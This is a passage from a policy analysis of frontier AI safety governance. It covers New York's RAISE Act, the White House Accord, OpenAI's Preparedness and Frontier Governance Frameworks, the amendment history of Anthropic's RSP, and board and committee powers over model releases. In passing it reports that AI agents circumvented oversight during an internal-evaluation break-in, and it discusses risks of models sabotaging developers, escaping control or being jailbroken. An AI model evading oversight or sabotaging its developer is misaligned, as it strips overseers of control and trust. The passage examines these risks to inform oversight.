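Much of the Code relies on words like "appropriate" and "suitable", so its value depends on whether the AI Office has people who can challenge a company's judgment. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter were worried about this, and on the day the Commission published the Code, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for much faster recruitment of technical specialists.

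### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

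Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It is stricter in some respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. This may matter more than the larger fines, because the department has experience regulating how companies organise themselves. It supervises banks and insurers, and already requires many of them to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, lacks that experience.

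### The White House Accord

The most specific American text on board oversight, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no legal force. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

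Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton can ask the companies what they have done, but the accord gives him no power to fine a company that does nothing.

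The accord also does not displace state law. SB 53 gives way where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, but the accord is an unenforceable promise, so it is neither a federal law nor a federal contract.

The accord could still have indirect legal effects. If a company sets up the promised committee, its members will start to receive safety warnings, and directors who consciously ignore warnings can face the second kind of oversight claim. A company that falsely claimed to have the promised controls could also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, since those controls are part of how it manages catastrophic risk. The accord is only days old, so it is too early to know whether it will change the work of any signatory's board.

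### One company, two documents

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework but sets few minimum standards for what the framework contains. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the developer to put only what the law requires in the framework and to keep more ambitious promises elsewhere.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legal compliance frameworks from their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026, with the Frontier Governance Framework, which is its official framework under California law but in Europe is only the public summary of a fuller document written for the Code of Practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework continues alongside both documents.

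Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI can be penalised only for breaking the weaker document. The coalition's September 2026 report is by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. Of the differences it points to, these three matter most here. The right-hand column draws on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
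|---|---|---|
| A model at the highest risk level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards, subject to conditions | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used inside the company | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight |

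The two documents describe the most dangerous biological capabilities in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework has an explicit rule to halt development. The newer document says that a model "may be approved for continued development" if its remaining risk is acceptable. This suggests that OpenAI would not approve it otherwise, but a prosecutor would prefer an explicit rule.

The "may solicit" wording in OpenAI's summary is a weaker example than it seems, because the Preparedness Framework also leaves OpenAI wide discretion. Under the framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing only if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The EU Code is stricter than both documents. It requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. The wording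 of OpenAI's summary does not change that commitment.

The critics' strongest point concerns the company's internal use of models. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's document covers internal models only in some cases and only for that one risk, so it may be narrower than both the statute and the Preparedness Framework. The break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal evaluations, before any release. The agents had circumvented oversight, but OpenAI could argue that a model under evaluation has not been "deployed" internally.

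The enforceable document covers more kinds of harm than the Preparedness Framework but makes fewer firm promises about them. It includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, far below the scale of harm that the Preparedness Framework addresses. It also has sections on loss of control and on harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no measurable threshold for it.

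The document is also vague about who is responsible. Its section on allocating responsibility names no officers. Under it, one OpenAI company is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", which covers the first of the Code's four responsibilities. The section mentions legal and compliance reviews but does not identify the executives who own the risks, the executive who monitors them or the person who provides assurance, though the fuller European document may. For more detail on how OpenAI decides on releases, the section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, so the enforceable document relies on the voluntary one for the part that matters most to internal governance.

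When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and the new document as applying the relevant parts to specific legal requirements. There is a good argument for having both documents. Laws define risks and models in their own terms, and a company may want to cover a model that falls below a legal computing threshold. If every promise carried a possible fine, companies would probably promise less, and the public would lose commitments that companies might otherwise have kept.

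The argument depends on OpenAI treating the voluntary document as binding, and its record on this is mixed. OpenAI paused some training when Astra approached the Critical threshold, which is consistent with the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI also promises in the framework to review it at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the text had not changed since April 2025 and still did not reflect the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI may have reviewed the text and decided not to change it. Under SB 53, an attorney general could sue a developer for failing to review its official framework, but not for missing an annual review promised only in a voluntary document.

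SB 53 still applies in part to the voluntary Preparedness Framework, because its ban on false statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. OpenAI is free to abandon a promise in the Preparedness Framework, but it could be fined for telling the public it had kept the promise when it knew it had not. A bold attorney general might also argue that the Preparedness Framework counts as a framework under SB 53, since it fits the statute's definition of documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI would answer that the statute requires "a" framework and that it has said which document that is. OpenAI's reading seems more natural, but no court appears to have considered the question.

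### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as reaching the "High" level in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier model. Within days, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release had broken SB 53.

Fortune reported the dispute that month. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework required a model at this level to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability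 with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. OpenAI did not believe the model had that autonomy.

The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating, and it does not appear to have announced any action since. In September, Not For Private Gain said only that "some have claimed" a violation, though it would have had every reason to cite an official finding if there were one.

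The outcome would depend on what a court decided one passage of OpenAI's framework required. If the passage was written to require what OpenAI says it does, there was no violation. But OpenAI wrote the passage and could have clarified it before the release instead of explaining it afterwards, and a court should not resolve every ambiguity in favor of a company that drafts loosely. The good-faith exemption would not necessarily help OpenAI, because it applies to misleading statements and not to a failure to comply with a framework.

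The allegation also relied on the Preparedness Framework, because the Frontier Governance Framework did not exist until May. If OpenAI released the same model today, the attorney general would start with the newer document. It describes three levels of cybersecurity risk but does not attach specific safeguards to them. In it, OpenAI promises to take "appropriate" safety measures and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The Midas Project could no longer point to a missing safeguard that the official framework required. The attorney general would have to show that OpenAI's measures were inappropriate as a whole, and technical experts would have to argue over evidence that is mostly held by OpenAI.

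The critics are therefore right that the two-document arrangement makes this kind of case harder to bring. But OpenAI's lawyers could conclude from the same dispute that a detailed promise in an enforceable document invites an expensive argument about drafting. As long as SB 53 lets companies decide what their frameworks contain, they will have good reason to keep their most precise promises out of the documents the state can enforce.

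## Who can propose and approve changes to a framework

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change it. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain a material change to its official framework within 30 days, but lets the company decide who may make the change. That choice affects how easily executives can loosen a safeguard that could delay a model.

### Anthropic's amendment rule

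Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record in a change log how it differs from the old one.

The board's right of approval is strong because the old rule stays in force until the directors agree to replace it. The two executives who propose changes also work under the policy every day, and an RSO who finds a rule awkward is well placed to propose changing it. Barring the RSO from making proposals would make little sense, since few people know better which rules fail in practice. But this arrangement means the board mostly hears the case for change from people the rule constrains.

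The LTBT has a right to be consulted on a proposal but cannot block it. The RSP sets no minimum time for the trustees to consider a proposal, and Anthropic does not have to publish their advice or answer it. English courts require more of a public body that consults people. It must consult while its plans can still change, explain those plans, allow enough time for a response and consider the response conscientiously. That test does not apply to a Delaware company, but Anthropic could adopt it by adding a few lines to the RSP.

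The trustees can veto Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. Anthropic gave them that power in an April 2026 amendment, and the board could remove it with another amendment after only consulting them. Their power to select part of the board protects them better.

The publication rule gives outsiders very little warning of changes. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Under the current wording, it can publish a change and start relying on it the same day. Anthropic must record the differences in the log but doesn't have to give reasons. It has usually given them anyway, though no entry records how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

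### Nine versions of the RSP

Anthropic took almost thirteen months to issue its first revision of the RSP, but in 2026 it issued five versions in under five months. The table draws on the change logs that Anthropic attaches to the policy and keeps online.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three; expanded the RSO's duties |
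| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy; ended the unilateral pledge to hold back unsafe models; introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; confirmed that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
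| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the LTBT request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; guaranteed it regular briefings |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; gave fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance; required Anthropic to disclose redactions |

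Some of these amendments strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 gave the trustees new powers, and a company that only wanted fewer constraints would have had no reason to add them. Other amendments are hard to classify. Version 3.4 gave the public more information about redactions but reduced the number of employees who could read the whole report. Anthropic justified the reduction by citing the sensitivity of some information and the growth of its staff.

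### OpenAI's amendment rule

OpenAI handles a change to its Preparedness Framework much as it handles a decision about a model. The SAG reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision for management. The SSC can examine what management has done, and the board can reverse it.

Anthropic's directors approve changes to their company's framework, whereas OpenAI's directors can only veto changes to theirs. If OpenAI's directors are slow to act, a new rule may govern a release before they discuss the rule. The section on responsibilities in the Frontier Governance Framework does not make clear who holds which decision right.

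OpenAI can also relax a safeguard without changing the framework's text. The 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

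On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face break-in. The April 2025 text was still in place in September, according to Not For Private Gain. If OpenAI follows that text, management will approve the replacement and so set the rules for Astra, a model the company has already begun to sell. The SSC could insist on approving the new version before it takes effect, but the 2025 procedure does not require this.

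### Other developers

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in 2025 contain much less information about amendments. Some of these companies have since replaced or supplemented their frameworks.

| Company and document | Who proposes changes | Who approves changes | Board's role in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
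| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Not stated | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews them before adoption | General board oversight, with no specific role in amendments |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |

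Microsoft comes closest to a public rule on who approves changes. It promises to discuss possible improvements every six months and names the officer who reviews them, though a duty to review changes is weaker than a power to reject them. The other four probably have internal procedures for approving changes, as large companies do for their policies, but they have not described them publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these companies follow their procedures, and an employee who thinks an executive bypassed one has no public rule to cite.

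### Version 2.0: the board stops approving tests

Under Anthropic's original policy, the company specified its tests for dangerous capabilities in advance and the board approved them. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced that arrangement with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever tests suited the purpose. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

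Anthropic's first year under the policy supports that explanation. The company replaced some placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy with tasks it considered better, and later acknowledged that one could read the old policy as requiring a formal amendment first. The policy also called for a sixfold "buffer", meaning roughly that a developer could scale up a model's training by that much before the model reached the threshold. Anthropic's tests were not designed to show that models had this buffer. Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet calculate it with confidence, and version 2.0 of the policy called for informal estimates instead.

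SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score after the change. It objected that Anthropic had replaced specific, measurable commitments with qualitative ones, which are harder for outsiders to check. Directors who are not specialists add little by approving the details of a biology test that will be obsolete in two months. But Anthropic could have asked them to approve something more durable, such as the standard a good test must meet or the margin of safety the company should keep. Instead, the directors gave up a right of approval, which left more of the judgment to the people running the company.

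### Version 2.2: eight days before a release

Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, changed a footnote about Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard set out how well the company had to protect the weights of its more dangerous models (the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy). It already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The change extended this exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, on May 22.

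Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It reasoned that the standard mainly addressed biological and chemical weapons, where the danger came from many people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique for defeating the safeguards across many requests, than through theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they did not much affect the risk.

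Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the release. He suspected that "sophisticated insiders" might include a large share of the technical staff, because the term appeared to cover anyone with access to systems that process the weights. He also pointed out that outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff from stealing the weights may struggle to stop those criminals too. More broadly, he complained that Anthropic had quietly lowered its security standard at the last minute.

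Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is plausible, but it does not explain why the company didn't make the change six weeks earlier, when it published version 2.1. Anthropic did not state in its log whether its security would have met the old standard on the day of the release. The amendment was a harmless clarification if so, but otherwise the company had changed a rule because it was about to break it. The amendment procedure did not require Anthropic to tell the public whether it would have met the old standard.

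### Version 3.0: the end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. In practice, this was a promise to pause if safety work fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that promise in Version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

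The old pledge to pause had an exception. From 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Pausing was still the rule until February 2026, but since then Anthropic has been required to delay only in particular circumstances.

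Anthropic describes two situations in which it must delay "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that can automate AI research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It must then delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions.

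Suppose Anthropic has trained a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe, while a careless rival is two months behind. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no secure lead, and the second does not apply because the rival has not contained the risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover, but it would be free to continue. Outsiders would probably want a firm promise most in this situation.

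Anthropic argues in its defence that the promise would make things worse. If careful developers stop while others continue, it says, the least careful will set the pace, and those that stopped will lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

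That argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding Anthropic's model prevents little harm. But a model that might sabotage its developer or escape control adds to the danger even if rivals' models are just as unsafe. A narrower amendment could have kept the duty to pause for the second kind of risk.

Critics focused on what Anthropic had given up. Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' capabilities. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode later listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among the Anthropic decisions he thought conflicted with its stated mission. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly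 decisions the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. These decisions are evidence of good intentions, but a company that delays one model voluntarily can also decide not to delay the next, and the old pledge was supposed to make Anthropic less dependent on its intentions.

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A critic could say that the company dropped the pledge just as it might have begun to matter. Anthropic could reply that the competitive problem it feared had not yet arisen, and that it was better to change the policy openly beforehand than in the week of a release. Anthropic handled this change well compared with version 2.2. It announced the rewrite, published a long explanation, and made clear that it was giving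 something up.

### Changing a threshold

A company can also change how much a promise requires by redefining the words in it. The commitments in version 3.0 depend on the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has revised its definition of that threshold twice. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which might double without doubling progress. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met this way if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

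Its reason was that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not indicate. But a chip shortage could cancel out a doubling in the pace of research caused by AI tools. When the shortage ended, the pace could double quickly, leaving the company less time to prepare. Anthropic partly covers this case by including a doubling that it "expects" as well as one it has observed, so whether the threshold works here depends on the company's own forecast.

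Anthropic may still meet the threshold soon under the new definition. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and in an amended version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193*. The prospectus also discussed possible policy updates intended to keep people in control of AI development, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Anthropic may therefore amend the RSP again around the time one of the policy's most important thresholds takes effect.

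Anthropic has also moved some of its promises to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is easier to change. The Roadmap contains public goals that the company expressly does not treat as hard commitments. The RSP requires Anthropic to share the Roadmap with the board and the LTBT, but does not require the board to approve changes to it. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

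So far Anthropic has at least kept a public record of changes to its goals. One goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that performed as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic removed the goal in October 2026 after judging that it had succeeded. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and describes the comparison behind that judgment, so readers can check whether the company met the goal. This would be harder if Anthropic had quietly reworded the goal.

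### Can a company bind itself?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a person who is bound only to himself is not bound at all, since he can release himself whenever he likes. The same objection applies to safety frameworks:

1. A rule constrains people only if it can stop them from doing something they want to do.
2. The leaders of an AI company can change its voluntary framework whenever they agree to.
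3. They will most want to change a rule when it stands in the way of something valuable, such as a release.
4. The framework therefore fails to constrain them when it matters most.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* calls Anthropic's RSP "the mast it untied", an allusion to the *Odyssey*. Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, and he orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Anthropic's directors are the closest thing it has to those sailors, but under the RSP they may loosen the company's commitments whenever its executives persuade them to.

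The second premise is the weak point in this argument because it treats a company's leaders as one person. An engineer or a sales director cannot ignore the RSP because the board might change it someday. Even the chief executive needs the RSO to join in a proposal, the directors to approve it, and the company to publish the result. Any of these people might refuse, and publication exposes the company to criticism from customers, staff and legislators. An amendable rule can therefore constrain a company to the extent that amending it is difficult or embarrassing. Version 2.2 suggests that a technical change can involve very little difficulty or embarrassment, and version 3.0 shows that a company may go ahead with a change that involves much more.

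There are also good reasons to allow amendments. Anthropic's three-month deadline pushed staff towards frequent, hurried tests, and its original rules specified methods that researchers soon improved on. If the company could never change such rules, employees would have to choose between following a bad rule and breaking it, and frequent justified violations would make the next violation easier to excuse. Companies would also promise less if they could not correct their mistakes. But these reasons do not justify letting a company loosen a safeguard a week before it releases the model that the safeguard covers.

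### Making amendments harder

A delay would address that problem most directly. For example, a company might have to wait 60 days before relying on any change that loosened a safeguard, while changes that tightened one took effect immediately. Under that rule, version 2.2 would have taken effect on July 13, 2025, 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the old security standard, hold back the model, or admit that it was departing from its policy. It could still have corrected the standard for later models.

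It can be hard to tell which changes loosen a safeguard. Anthropic could reasonably describe its July 2026 change to the research threshold as a clarification, while a critic could just as reasonably call it a loosening. Someone other than the executives proposing a change should decide whether it loosens a safeguard. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could do this, and could also waive the delay in an emergency, for instance if following an old rule would expose a newly discovered security flaw.

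Anthropic could go further and require the trustees' approval for any loosening of its framework. This would modestly extend their existing veto over outside reviewers and stop the board from removing that veto without their consent. The protection would be weaker if the trustees could themselves be overruled, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the LTBT. OpenAI could similarly require the SSC's approval before a new version of the Preparedness Framework takes effect.

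A company could also put a few core promises in its charter, which under Delaware law it can generally amend only with the approval of both its board and its shareholders. That would make sudden changes difficult, but shareholders have a financial interest in faster releases and may willingly approve a looser rule. The charter would suit a promise such as "the board must approve every loosening of the safety framework", but not technical details that need frequent correction, such as a list of biology tests.

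The easiest remedy is to publish better reasons. With each amendment, a company could state whether any current or forthcoming model would fail the old rule, how the directors voted, and what the people it consulted advised. It could withhold details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's explanation of version 2.2 discussed several kinds of threat, but a sentence on whether Claude Opus 4 met the original standard would have been more useful than the rest of the explanation. OpenAI can answer the same question about Astra when it publishes its rewritten framework.

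## Who decides on a model, and when a board can stop it

Anthropic's directors must approve any change to the RSP, even to a footnote, but the company can usually release a new model without their approval. Changing a framework means setting the rule for every later model, while deciding under one means judging whether a single model meets the existing rule. The frameworks leave so much to judgment that the people who apply a rule can matter as much as the people who wrote it. Executives who want to release a risky model do not need to raise a threshold if they can persuade themselves that the model has not reached it.

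Anthropic gives the final say on these two kinds of decision to different people, whereas OpenAI uses one procedure for both.

### Anthropic's Risk Report procedure

Anthropic sets out its main judgments about danger in the Risk Report. Under the RSP, each report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
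3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report along with the criticism. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans to develop or deploy models that follow from it.
4. The two officers promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the LTBT.

Anthropic does not say what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, so either can hold up a plan.

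Sending the criticism to the directors is a good rule. If a staff biologist thought a test was too easy, the directors can read the objection in the biologist's own words instead of a manager's summary. But they read it after the officers have decided. The board still has its ordinary power under company law to overrule the chief executive, though by then customers may already be using the model.

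Anthropic also publishes the reports every three to six months, not with each model release, and the RSO approves the relevant decisions between reports. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model, but the RSP does not expressly require that analysis to go through the four steps. A model released the week after one report could therefore be on sale for nearly six months before the directors receive the next.

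For models that stay inside the company, part of the review happens after the decision to use them, so it is useful but cannot stop that decision. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier ones. In its next Risk Report, it must also explain how it decided to use any such model between reports and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

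### When Anthropic's board and trustees must approve

The board and the LTBT have a much stronger right when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, because both must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that its models add relatively little danger, given the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway.

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent. The company adds filters and hires people to try to get past them.

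In one version of the story, the testers work for a month and get nothing useful. The experts conclude that the model adds very little danger. They mention that two rivals sell similar models with weaker filters, but their conclusion does not depend on them. The chief executive and the RSO can approve the report themselves, and the directors and trustees hear about it afterwards.

In another version, the testers get past the filters in an afternoon. The experts conclude that the model could help a terrorist. They recommend releasing it anyway, because the terrorist could get the same help from either rival and withholding the model would prevent few attacks. Without the rivals, they would have no case for release. The board and the LTBT must both approve the report, so either can block it.

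One way to tell the two situations apart is to cross out every sentence about other companies and see whether the argument still works. Anthropic has not put this or any other test for it into the RSP. It also has not said who decides whether the comparison plays a "major" role, though the RSO makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. If the testers had needed two weeks to get past the filters, the drafters could call the remaining risk "low" and mention the rivals in passing, or call it "moderate" and rely on the comparison with them. Only the second draft would need the approval of the board and the trustees, even though the evidence would be the same. The officers who want to go ahead can therefore influence whether they need that approval.

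Two things limit this problem. The board and the LTBT receive the report and the criticism either way, so they can object that the report relies on the comparison with rivals more than Anthropic acknowledges. Also, when Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and rests its case even "partly" on that comparison, it must add an analysis of its rivals, the benefits of continuing, and its own efforts to warn the public and press for regulation. Those sections should prompt a director to ask why nobody requested the board's approval.

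It makes sense to single out arguments about rivals, because in a competitive industry somebody can nearly always make one, and they get easier to make as other companies get more careless. But the exception doesn't cover what may be the more dangerous mistake, which is wrongly believing that a model is safe. A company that makes this mistake will not watch for the risk, though it probably would if it had openly admitted it. At Anthropic, only two officers have to agree for this to happen.

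The board could remove the trustees' right to block such a release after only consulting them, just as it could remove their veto over outside reviewers.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI sends each model that its Preparedness Framework covers through a longer process:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts.
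3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned protections and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and suggest better ones.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation and accepts whatever risk remains.
5. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports from management. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

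The SAG can slow a release by asking for more evidence, but only if management is willing to wait. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Suppose the SAG finds that the filters on a model with strong hacking skills do not work, and recommends three more weeks of repairs. The chief executive could still release the model the next morning. OpenAI must record the SAG's decision and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, so staff might discover that management had overruled it. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release but does not expressly promise to mention that the SAG disagreed.

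The SAG may also review less than the 2025 framework implies. Under the framework, the SAG reviews the Capabilities Report for every covered model, but OpenAI wrote in a blog post of November 18, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This wording is weak evidence of a change, since it could be loose drafting, and OpenAI could easily clarify it. But if the review is now optional, someone in management decides which models the group sees, and the SAG's advice may be missing in the cases where management least wants to hear it.

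It is also unclear who writes the reports. When OpenAI announced the framework in December 2023, it gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, whose reports would go to the SAG and management, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). In a February 2025 update, OpenAI (2025) still described the team as responsible for identifying, forecasting and measuring dangerous abilities. OpenAI denies later claims that it disbanded the team.

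The framework does not help settle the dispute, because OpenAI did not specify in it which staff compile the two reports. OpenAI could move the testers into other departments without breaking any promise in the document. Whether a team called Preparedness still exists matters less than who now writes the reports and whether those people answer to an executive who wants the model released.

### The SSC's power to halt a release

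OpenAI's board has had some power over releases since the first version of the framework in 2023, when the company gave the full board a veto over management's decisions. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024), OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models. The committee and the board had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI released that month.

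In 2024, OpenAI also planned to write "clearly defined success criteria for model launches" into an integrated safety framework, which the SSC would approve. The right to approve it would have let the committee set the standard for a release as well as check whether each model met it. But the new Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, did not mention this right.

The restructuring agreements of October 2025 strengthened the SSC's position. Under the Delaware terms, published by the state government's news service (Delaware News, 2025), the committee itself, and not just the board, can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the risk thresholds would permit release. For example, a chatbot might fall well below the thresholds for weapons, hacking and self-improvement, yet encourage dangerous delusions in some trial users. The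 SSC could stop its release even though nothing in the Preparedness Framework would.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, contains similar terms. According to Not For Private Gain's summary, paragraph 11 covers the power to require safeguards and halt releases, and paragraph 9 makes the SSC responsible for overseeing safety and security. The coalition also links paragraph 9 to a contract that gives the committee a right to approve the for-profit company's actions in that area.

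A right of approval would be the stronger of the two, because OpenAI would have to bring a release to the committee and wait for an answer. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders do not know:

- which releases need the committee's approval, if any do
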